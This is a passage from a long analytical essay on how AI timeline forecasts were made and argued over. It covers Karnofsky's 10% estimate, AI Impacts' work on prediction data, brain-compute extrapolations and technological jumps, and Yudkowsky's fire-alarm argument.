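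He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind in about 1994, sixteen years later than his earlier date. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

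Some famous predictions from the period were milder than their reputation, or may never have been made. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. In a 1972 survey that Michie published in 1973, only 27% of 67 computer scientists expected computers to reach adult human level within twenty years.

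Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialist rules to narrow commercial tasks.

Karnofsky concluded that researchers had raised only one real false alarm about human-level AI, which was too few to count strongly against his estimate. He thought it right to discount researchers' forecasts somewhat, because people tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field, but he would have done that anyway. He admitted a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the optimists of the 1960s. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found their best critic, Dreyfus, persuasive, but he could not be sure.

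The history is less reassuring than Karnofsky thought. If experts rarely predicted after 1973 that human-level AI was near, they had few chances to be wrong. The one time leading researchers widely expected it within a few decades, they were mistaken. A single case proves little, but there was no successful forecast to weigh against it.

### What would have lowered the number

Karnofsky described what would have led him to a lower probability. The most important findings would have been a longer and more varied list of open problems, and lower estimates from the advisers who drew up the list. He would also have thought quite differently if the surveys had given a much later date for a 10% chance, or if computers had clearly been several decades away from matching the brain's processing power.

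The evidence could have gone against him, so he was not simply describing his uncertainty. But the two findings that mattered most to him came from the same few people. If the group overlooked a difficulty, its list would be too short and its probabilities too high, so the agreement between the two findings was weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would have been.

### Why a threshold replaces the median

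Karnofsky gave no median date. He thought the only defensible position on timing was very high uncertainty, and wrote in the companion post that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". To make his decision, he only needed to judge whether the chance within a fixed period was high enough. This is easier than estimating a full set of dates, because it does not require an opinion on what happens in 2060 or 2150.

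Here are three invented forecasters answering in 2016. As before, the last two columns come from joining the stated points with straight lines, starting from zero in the year of the forecast.

| | 10% by | 50% by | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster C | 2036 | 2040 | 10% | 50% |
| Forecaster D | 2036 | 2070 | 10% | about 15% |
| Forecaster E | 2045 | 2050 | about 7% | about 8% |

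C's median is thirty years earlier than D's, and they would disagree sharply about the late 2030s. But both give a 10% chance by 2036, so a funder who acts on at least a 10% chance within twenty years should make the same decision whichever of them is right. E's median is twenty years earlier than D's, but E gives less than a 10% chance by 2036. Ranking the three by median would put E ahead of D, even though the funder should act on D's forecast and not on E's.

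The rule also discards information. C thinks AI is as likely as not to arrive by 2040, and so has reason to spend faster than D and to prefer projects that finish within 24 years. If the funder had chosen 24 years instead of 20, C's probability would be more than three times D's. A funder can use a threshold to decide whether to start, but needs probabilities for more dates to decide how to spread the work over time.

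Karnofsky chose 20 years partly because philanthropy often works slowly, by supporting new organisations and fields of research over decades. A possibility 20 years away was therefore in a sense already urgent. He also thought early safety research was more likely to be useful if AI came soon. He had previously given much weight to the objection that such research would not apply to the AI eventually built, but that objection is weaker if the AI is at most 20 years away. He had also found enough technical problems that were worth working on whenever AI arrived.

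His own beliefs seem to have resembled D's. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), someone who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, recalled the probabilities he had published in 2021: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He said they also broadly described his views for several years before that.

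Muehlhauser had worked from much of the same evidence, and his 70% interval for HLMI ran from roughly 10 to 120 years. The interval shows how uncertain he was, but it does not quite settle whether he met Karnofsky's threshold of a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Spread evenly, 70% over 110 years is about 0.6 percentage points a year. If he gave HLMI a 5% chance in the first ten years, he would reach about 11% by the twentieth. If he gave it almost no chance in those years, which would fit his confident prediction for that decade, he would reach only about 6%. Transformative AI was the easier milestone, so his probability for it could have been higher. He and Karnofsky could agree that people knew very little about timelines and still disagree about whether the chance of early AI was above 10%.

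### The ten percent as a discount

Open Philanthropy chose causes by asking how important they were, how neglected, and how tractable, meaning how much good extra work could do. The 10% figure was part of its assessment of importance. In its work on US policy, Open Philanthropy had considered changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were so much higher that they more than made up for the discount he applied for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years."

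The discount multiplies a cause's stakes by the chance that it will matter in the period. A cause with a 10% chance must therefore have stakes ten times as high to tie with an equally neglected and tractable cause that is certain to matter. If the chance is 1%, the stakes must be a hundred times as high. Karnofsky never estimated the ratio, but he compared AI with other developments that might change the world as much, including very cheap clean energy and the ability to redesign the human body. He did not think most of them were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years. The main exception was pandemics, on which Open Philanthropy was already working.

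The 20-year forecast raised AI's priority at Open Philanthropy, but Karnofsky wrote that AI would have been a focus area even if he had thought the chance negligible. He saw few very large grants that were ready to make, so in 2016 he mainly committed senior staff time. He planned a formal review in about a year.

The 10% is also only one of the numbers that a full comparison needs. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the period, that it would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a well-funded field could prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. The chance that the field makes the difference is

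0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in ten thousand. The last two figures are invented, but Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", since he expected people to take precautions. He also reported very large disagreements about its size, and worried separately about people misusing AI. Much of his case therefore depended on numbers that he had investigated less than the 10%.

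### Karnofsky's change of mind and Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had once objected to arguments that multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes. In a "Pascal's mugging", someone asks you to pay for a tiny chance of a vast benefit, and if the promised benefit is large enough, the calculation always favours paying, however weak the reason for believing in it. Many of the MIRI supporters he met made roughly this argument, saying MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. The term came from MIRI, which consistently rejected such arguments.

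Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published later in 2016, describes how Karnofsky's view of AI risk changed. When he first heard about the risks of AI in 2007, he found them fascinating and worth more attention. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI's ideas, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to give. In 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI. His best guess at the missing counterargument was that advanced AI could be a tool, which offers people information and options, instead of an agent, which pursues goals on its own.

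Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues seemed to have neither an interest in the risks nor a particular reason to dismiss them. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a good deal of praise, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none of those he saw from AI researchers used his argument about tools. Reports from the conference of January 2015 convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

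He changed his mind about timing during 2015, after coming to think that the risk was real. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he said he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists. He now thought the community had been "early to highlight an important issue".

He still objected to Pascal's mugging. In the May 2016 post he repeated that being unable to prove a probability very low is no reason to call it reasonably high. He argued that his own case was different because Open Philanthropy had investigated every angle it could think of, and the results could have lowered his estimate. He also felt able to tell 10% from smaller probabilities. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, and gave the same estimate for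 a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer. Without an investigation, he said, these might have looked about as likely as transformative AI. He thought it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further work, or new information, to bring his estimate for transformative AI below 10%.

This answers the charge about the size of the probability, since someone who refused to act on any 10% chance would have to ignore many ordinary risks. The charge about the grounds for the probability is harder to answer, because part of his case still rested on the absence of reasons against it. He wrote that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%, and that no clear limits to deep learning had come up in his discussions. He admitted that nobody knew how many problems remained in AI. The positive support for 10% rather than 3% came mainly from his advisers' judgement, and none of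 them had a checkable record of similar forecasts.

The later multiplication raises the problem of Pascal's mugging again. One chance in ten thousand is not absurdly small for the effect of a whole field, and governments and insurers act on chances of that size. But each extra estimate in the product needs its own justification, and Karnofsky had not investigated the chance of catastrophe or the value of early research as closely as the date. A ten percent chance is large enough to avoid Pascal's mugging on whether transformative AI might come soon, but whether he also avoided it on what a donor could do about it depends on those other estimates.

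### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky did not expect the post to persuade people outside Open Philanthropy. His view depended on many conversations that nobody had written up. He thought readers could reach the same view of the open problems only by becoming experts or building close relationships with experts. Readers could check what he wrote about surveys and computing trends, but he said those alone would not justify the 10% estimate.

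The advisers were Karnofsky's friends. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, they were early in their careers, and he said plainly that they did not represent AI researchers as a whole. Amodei and Steinhardt had been close to the subject since at least 2013, when they and Karnofsky met with MIRI to discuss its strategy, according to Open Philanthropy's earlier report on the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Karnofsky considered all three advisers to be at the cutting edge of their field, and they were willing to spend months on speculative work that would do little for their careers. Olah's later work supports this judgement of his ability. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits him with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But the advisers' skill at research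 doesn't show that they could predict when research would succeed.

In the companion post, Karnofsky listed the risk that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" with its advisers and other effective altruists. To test this, the staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, looking especially for critics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were senior, and most seemed generally supportive. Only a couple were highly sceptical, though a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the risks of AI. The conversations show that few of these researchers found the plan absurd, but they can't confirm the ten percent estimate, because the researchers had never tried to estimate that probability themselves.

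Events cannot test the claim very well either. If no transformative AI exists in 2036, the 10% estimate from 2016 could still have been right, since something with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. The usual remedy is to judge a forecaster on many predictions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such track records among forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because people had often stated their forecasts too vaguely to score.

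### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Some critics thought Karnofsky had relied too heavily on weak evidence, but Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy had understated the danger. In his 2025 post, he argued that it had promoted overly long timelines, and he did not accept public statements giving a 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He asked readers to imagine a passenger on a ship that has struck an iceberg, shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. As a few people begin to listen, a man in an expensive suit announces that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week.

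The commenter who was evidently Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought Yudkowsky was confusing good predictions with good decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a share and how to limit losses without working out the probability of every future price. He added that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted Open Philanthropy to put less effort into policy, which he still thought would have been a mistake.

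Another commenter quoted the May 2016 post to show that the possibility of AI within 20 years had changed what Open Philanthropy did. He wrote that the staff would have made massively different choices on AI safety if they had done what was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away. Yudkowsky replied that this did not settle what would have happened without the man in the suit. He suspected that Open Philanthropy's moderate tone had made others less alarmed, and that researchers paid to prepare for an unlikely event would write papers that did more harm than good.

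The replies are persuasive about how Open Philanthropy made its own decisions, because Karnofsky had already said in 2016 that the 20-year view was raising the priority of AI. They do less to answer Yudkowsky's complaint about the effect on other people, and neither side offered much evidence about that effect. His comparison also begins after the ship has hit the iceberg, whereas the dispute in 2016 was about whether there was an iceberg nearby.

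Stating a minimum caused part of the trouble. Karnofsky wrote "at least 10%", and people who repeated the claim often dropped the first two words. He later said he could have sympathised with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40 or 50%. His own decision would have been the same at 10% or 40%, so he had little reason to work out which was closer. But a reader deciding whether to leave a job or start a ten-year research project might have decided differently at 40%, and the post gave them no way to tell which figure to use.

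## AI Impacts' view: timeline claims can be checked against data

Karnofsky admitted that readers could not check most of the evidence for his ten percent estimate. Grace and Christiano wanted evidence that anyone could look up, question and correct. AI Impacts grew out of their experiment in ranking philanthropic causes, where they laid out arguments in a fixed structure and revised them through discussion. They later narrowed the project to AI, on which many decisions depended, including their own. AI Impacts says they also replaced the "fragile" argument structure with a more forgiving web of pages.

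Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, gave two premises for the work. The first was that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter, because it makes a big difference whether people have seven years to prepare or seventy, and whether the transition takes a week or a decade. The second was that available data could substantially improve people's guesses about those details. For example, researchers could track progress in the subfields of AI or measure how much extra labour speeds up software. She planned to answer many small questions first and build up to the large one.

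Grace expected the small questions to take little effort to study because so few people had worked on them. After some rough calculations for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, she claimed that at the current level of research people could learn interesting things "fairly cheaply". AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* lists more possible studies, including one of mathematical conjectures that would go back to ancient and Enlightenment mathematicians.

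AI Impacts had little money, so its work had to be cheap. A donation to MIRI paid for a better website, according to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015). In July 2015, FHI gave $8,700 and FLI gave $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected these two grants to pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy added $32,000 in 2016 and $100,000 over two years in 2018, bringing the total for the four grants to about $190,000. Grace liked to contrast AI with climate change, which had prompted hundreds of millions of dollars of research on prediction alone, according to 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts later became known for its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, but much of its early work used data that other people had already gathered.

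### An error in the record of past predictions

The first large dataset was the one used in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range.

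Armstrong and Sotala then compared experts' predictions with everyone else's. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

Grace found that Armstrong and Sotala had not compared experts with non-experts. Their public spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. One of its eight labels was "expert authority", and in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she pointed out that exactly 62 predictions had that label. It seemed to cover experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement, and other people who relied on what experts thought. An expert who offered a model or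 an argument was counted among the supposed non-experts. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others were in both groups, because the collection included several predictions by each of them.

Both of the paper's authors accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace had caught it because the data were public. Armstrong then counted the predictions again, this time in four groups:

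| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

"AGI researchers" here means people who try to build human-level AI directly, while most AI researchers work on narrower abilities. The 54% is probably seven predictions out of 13. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still thought every group except the last favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

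The correction removed the evidence that experts and laypeople predict alike, but it did not show that experts predict well. Groups can predict different dates because they know different things or because they attract different kinds of people. The correction also did not affect Armstrong and Sotala's other reasons for doubt, including gaps of fifty years between experts' predicted dates.

AI Impacts also edited the collection, removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed and ended up with 65 predictions. With Armstrong's way of reading each statement, the median stayed at 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead records the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than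 not, which gives a median of 2037. This method can produce dates that are too late, since someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000.

The predictions were not independent of each other, and editing could not change that. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

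### How large the biases are

People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect it later. One reason, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, is that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not hold. To estimate the resulting bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who gave a date only because someone asked them.

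In public statements since 2000, AI researchers' median predicted date was 2051, while the AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed gave 2062. For AGI researchers, the median was 2033 in public statements, compared with 2031 and 2040 in two surveys. The date from another survey, whose respondents mostly worked outside AI, was 23 years later than the date from comparable statements. In three more surveys, the date fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts put the difference between surveys and statements at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. The comparison is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements.

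The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was larger. Their median predictions, 2033 and 2051, are 18 years apart. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, the gap elsewhere in the two sets of predictions ranges from about five years to at least sixty.

AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* offers several explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as most people do. They may be close enough to the work to see that AI really is coming soon. Or people who already expected AI soon may be more likely to enter the subfield. Grace noticed that the AGI predictions looked like the more optimistic half of the other AI researchers' predictions, as one would expect if optimists had gone into AGI research. But the pattern would look similar if AGI researchers knew more and some other AI researchers had learned what they knew.

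How readers explain the gap affects how they adjust the dates. Someone who attributes the whole gap to selection bias, and adds ten years for publication bias, will turn an AGI researcher's 2033 into about 2060. But if AGI researchers know best, most of the gap needs no correction, and everyone else's dates should move earlier. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours the selection explanation and estimates the bias at decades. That is plausible, but the gap between the groups can't establish it.

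The "Maes-Garreau law" holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the predicted dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the law in 2007, but by then nobody had kept her data.

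Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of the people behind 55 predictions of human-level AI. Only 12 (22%) predicted AI within five years of their own expected death. AI Impacts relied on the correlation between people's age and the number of years until AI they predicted. This would be strongly negative if everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, but it was −0.017, as already mentioned. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might hold for uploading but not for human-level AI, because only uploading could save a person from death fairly directly. The result is also some evidence against wishful thinking in general. A more direct test would be whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

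AI Impacts found more support for the complaint that AI is always predicted to be the same number of years away. Predictions made before and after 2000 were for a similar number of years ahead. The exceptions were the six made before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. However, most of the predictions were made within a twenty-year period, so estimates had little time to change.

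### When computers match the brain

AI Impacts also examined the idea that human-level AI will arrive once computers are as powerful as brains. To get a date from that idea, a forecaster needs to know how much computation a brain does, how fast computing is getting cheaper, and how cheap that much computation must become for human-level AI to arrive.

Most people measured the brain's computing power in operations per second. In 2015 AI Impacts tried measuring it in "traversed edges per second", according to the Future of Life Institute. This supercomputer benchmark measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a large network. It suits the brain, where neurons constantly send signals to each other, because it covers moving information as well as calculating with it.

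The steps are easiest to follow in prices. Muehlhauser quotes an AI Impacts estimate from 2015, based on Moravec's method, that a brain's worth of computing already cost about $3 an hour. Suppose it starts to matter at $100 an hour, the wage that AI Impacts used in another estimate. By Moravec's method, computers had already passed that point. Now suppose that the brain does a million times as much computation as his method implies. A brain's worth would then have cost $3 million an hour in 2015, so the price has to fall by a factor of 30,000. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every *T* years, the year when this happens is

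2015 + *T* × log₁₀(price in 2015 ÷ $100).

The base-10 logarithm of 30,000 is about 4.5. Bostrom thought ordinary computers were improving at a rate that makes *T* 6.7 years. At that rate, the price takes 30 years to fall far enough, which gives 2045. The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and for a faster rate. The multiples in the first column and the four-year rate are invented.

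| Brain's computation, compared with Moravec's method | Price per hour in 2015 | Year, if ten times cheaper every 4 years | Year, if ten times cheaper every 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $3 | already | already |
| A thousand times | $3,000 | 2021 | 2025 |
| A million times | $3 million | 2033 | 2045 |
| A billion times | $3 billion | 2045 | 2065 |
| A trillion times | $3 trillion | 2057 | 2085 |

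Each extra factor of a thousand delays the date by 12 years at the faster rate and 20 at the slower one. The estimates of the brain's computation that Muehlhauser had seen differed by many orders of magnitude, so a forecaster could move the date by decades by choosing a different estimate.

The published results varied just as much. Besides the estimate based on Moravec's method, AI Impacts listed one that gave about 2019. Another used figures from participants in a workshop on brain emulation and gave 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on the assumptions. The latest put the key date between 2042 and 2087. The date also depends on the target price. Moravec said in 2009 that a computer equal to the brain would cost $1,000 in 20 to 30 years. A price of $1,000 is much harder to reach than $3 an hour, which comes to about $26,000 for a year of constant use.

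Muehlhauser thought that perhaps the most important weakness of these estimates was that they measured computing power only in operations per second, which left out better algorithms and other advances that could matter a great deal. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck, and he used honeybees to illustrate this. Engineers had probably had as much computing power as a honeybee's brain for some time, but they still could not build tiny robots that found their own energy and built homes together in the wild. Forecasters sometimes added extra years for software, but every such allowance he had seen looked like a guess.

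AI Impacts had not claimed that hardware would be enough. It wrote in its project summary that it wanted to know when hardware could do what the brain does "given the right software". Muehlhauser agreed that large amounts of computation can make up for crude algorithms, so cheaper hardware could still bring AI sooner. Grace thought people should expect AI later if hardware progress slowed. In 2016 she was trying to find out how much hardware contributed compared with better algorithms. Without that estimate, the date when computers match the brain can't serve as a forecast of human-level AI. Human-level AI could come before that date, because good algorithms might need less computation than the brain uses. Developers can also spend more on computation, and OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months.

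### How often technology jumps

Extrapolating a trend works badly if progress comes in jumps, which AI Impacts called discontinuities. If steady progress would produce human-level AI in 2100, a jump in 2040 worth 30 years of progress would bring the date forward to 2070, and a jump worth 60 years would produce it immediately. Some people expected AI to be especially prone to jumps, because algorithms do not need factories and could in principle improve as fast as someone has a lucky idea. Grace replied that people had long experience with other technologies and could check how often those had jumped.

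She measured the size of a jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were her largest example. In the 1,100 years before them, the power of explosives relative to their weight had doubled less than twice. The first nuclear weapons then added more than eleven doublings. If the earlier progress was exponential, with two doublings in 1,100 years, each doubling took 550 years, and eleven of them would have taken

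11 × 550 = 6,050 years.

Grace rounded this to about 6,000 years and called the exponential assumption conservative. If explosives had instead improved by the same amount each year, the jump would have equaled about three million years of progress.

The choice of trend matters more when the jump is smaller. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. The highest temperature at which one worked rose from 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in the 1980s. In 1986 scientists discovered a new class of ceramics, which raised the record to 130 kelvin within seven years. Grace called this close to 100 years of progress. With her figures, the whole advance is worth about 290 years if the earlier rise is extended as a straight line, and about 55 if it is extended as an exponential. Both are large jumps, but only the first is over a century.

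By September 2016, Grace had found only one technology, nuclear weapons, with a jump worth substantially more than 100 years of progress. Most of the technologies she had studied showed either no jump or one worth 10 to 30 years. She concluded that big jumps were "fairly rare" and should not be "the default expectation". By April 2020, AI Impacts had widened the study to 37 technological trends, according to an update that appears alongside its *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*.

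Grace's finding was evidence against AGI arriving through one enormous leap, but it did not mean AGI was far away. Steady progress can be fast, and a moderate jump can matter a lot to someone making decisions. If a trend pointed to transformative AI in 2055, a jump worth 20 years would bring it forward to 2035, just inside the period Karnofsky cared about.

AI Impacts had set out to collect examples of abrupt progress, so its historical cases probably include more jumps than a random sample of technologies would. This bias strengthens Grace's conclusion, since large jumps were uncommon even among cases chosen partly because they looked abrupt. A more serious worry is that the best records come from physical technologies with a simple measure of performance, such as temperature or explosive power. AI had no such measure, and even in a single game like Go, whether a new program counts as a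 jump depends on the earlier trend used for comparison. If software progresses differently, the history of explosives and superconductors may be of little use in predicting it.

Grace answered that people could also observe AI itself. Its progress depended largely on hardware and software, and both were already improving measurably. She applied the same reasoning to an intelligence explosion. Intelligent beings were already doing AI research, so researchers could try to measure how much improvement a year of effort produced, instead of assuming that the process could run at any speed.

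She had not yet made that measurement in 2016. A large jump also does not have to surprise everyone. Physicists began to consider nuclear energy in 1939, six years before the first nuclear test, so they had some warning of that jump, the largest Grace had found.

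## Yudkowsky's view: there will be no agreed warning before AGI

In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi said he was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Grace thought physicists had had some warning of nuclear energy, but Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, stressed that even Fermi had not known how to read the signs. Yudkowsky expected that experts would likewise disagree about what each advance in AI meant until AGI existed, and that anyone who waited for them to agree before working on AI safety would therefore start too late.

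### What a fire alarm does

The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané reported in 1968. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees only calm faces.

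A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky could not remember a fire alarm that had gone off because of a real fire, and he thought smoke under a door was better evidence of one. Yet people leave the building when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. He concluded that people who hesitate are afraid of looking foolish and mistake that fear for doubt about the fire.

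He suspected the same of people who called AGI too uncertain to act on, and he asked them to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right response. If they would then feel comfortable joining in, uncertainty about the date was not what had stopped them, because the probability would be the same as before.

### Why an invention feels far away

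Some people argued that safety work should start later because AGI was still too distant for it to be useful. Yudkowsky borrowed Russell's reply that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. He argued that someone who really had a plan to start later could say which projects should begin when. He wrote that nobody had convincingly described a future warning, how much time it would leave, and what work should begin only then.

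He also doubted that experts would notice when AGI was close. His example was Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Yudkowsky thought experts say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels much the same whether the invention is two years away or fifty.

Yudkowsky expected most AI researchers to be even worse placed than Wright and Fermi to judge how close the goal was, because the date depends on what the leading project knows, and most of the field does not know it. Tools also improve quickly. He asked on Twitter how old a neural network result had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so how hard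 it feels is weak evidence of how much remains.

Yudkowsky's two historical cases are weak evidence because he chose inventions that arrived soon after an expert had doubted them. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, also titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader pointed to the opposite problem by raising the old complaint that AI is always "ten years away".

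What matters is how often experts say "decades" when an invention is close, compared with when it is distant. Suppose you give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and then a leading researcher tells you it is decades away. Suppose also that experts say this 95% of the time when the invention really is distant. If they say it 80% of the time when it is close, your estimate should become

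(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%,

so you have learned almost nothing. If they say it only 10% of the time when it is close, your estimate should fall to about 1.2%. These figures are invented. Yudkowsky's argument needs something like the first case, and two anecdotes can't show that we are in it.

### The two-year challenge

Yudkowsky had more direct evidence that confident claims that AGI was far off were not based on any model of the field. At a conference he did not name, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

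One panellist named a robot that puts away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Guessing gets half the answers right. The panellist said a recent system had scored between 50 and 60%, and that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years.

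In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that this prediction had one year left, which puts its deadline in late 2018 or early 2019. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a system scored 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions in May 2019. Another reached 89.0% on a related set in June, and a third reached 90.1% on the standard set that November. The panellist was therefore right, but only by some months.

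In 2017, Yudkowsky thought the prediction was already in trouble, and cited a paper with scores of up to 70%. Kocijan and colleagues list no such result in their timeline, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score better than chance on the original examples was 57.1%, in 2018.

The dishwasher feat is harder to date, because the panellist did not say how many dishes the robot had to put away or how reliably. Later results on loading, a related task, suggest that the feat remained out of reach for the two years in question and probably for several more. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), a humanoid robot using the best control method passed a plate from one hand to the other in 90% of attempts and got it into the rack in 70%. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports official results for one system, which loaded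 the dishwasher in a simulated kitchen in 7 of 30 attempts.

Both panellists were right, which slightly weakens Yudkowsky's claim that experts can hardly predict even two years ahead. He put more weight on the panel's silence, arguing that people who knew what would be impossible in ten years should have had easier two-year predictions ready. But he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, so the panellists had to find the limit of what AI would be able to do. Someone can be sure that it won't snow in July without knowing the date of the last frost. The panel's hesitation shows that they could not locate that limit, but it is weaker evidence that they had no grounds for thinking AGI was far beyond it.

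Events after the Winograd result fit the essay better. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, concluded with their co-authors in the 2022 paper that solving it did not show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem. *WinoGrande* (2019) had already introduced a harder set of questions, on which the best system tested scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people.

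Yudkowsky had said that people could always respond to a success this way, and that they would often be right, because AI's first successes at impressive tasks tend to come where people have most overestimated the difficulty. Like Bostrom, he gave chess as an example. He drew a more worrying lesson from AlphaGo, but he knew others could argue that Go had merely turned out to be easy, so he expected no feat short of AGI to settle the matter.

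### An unknown date and a near one

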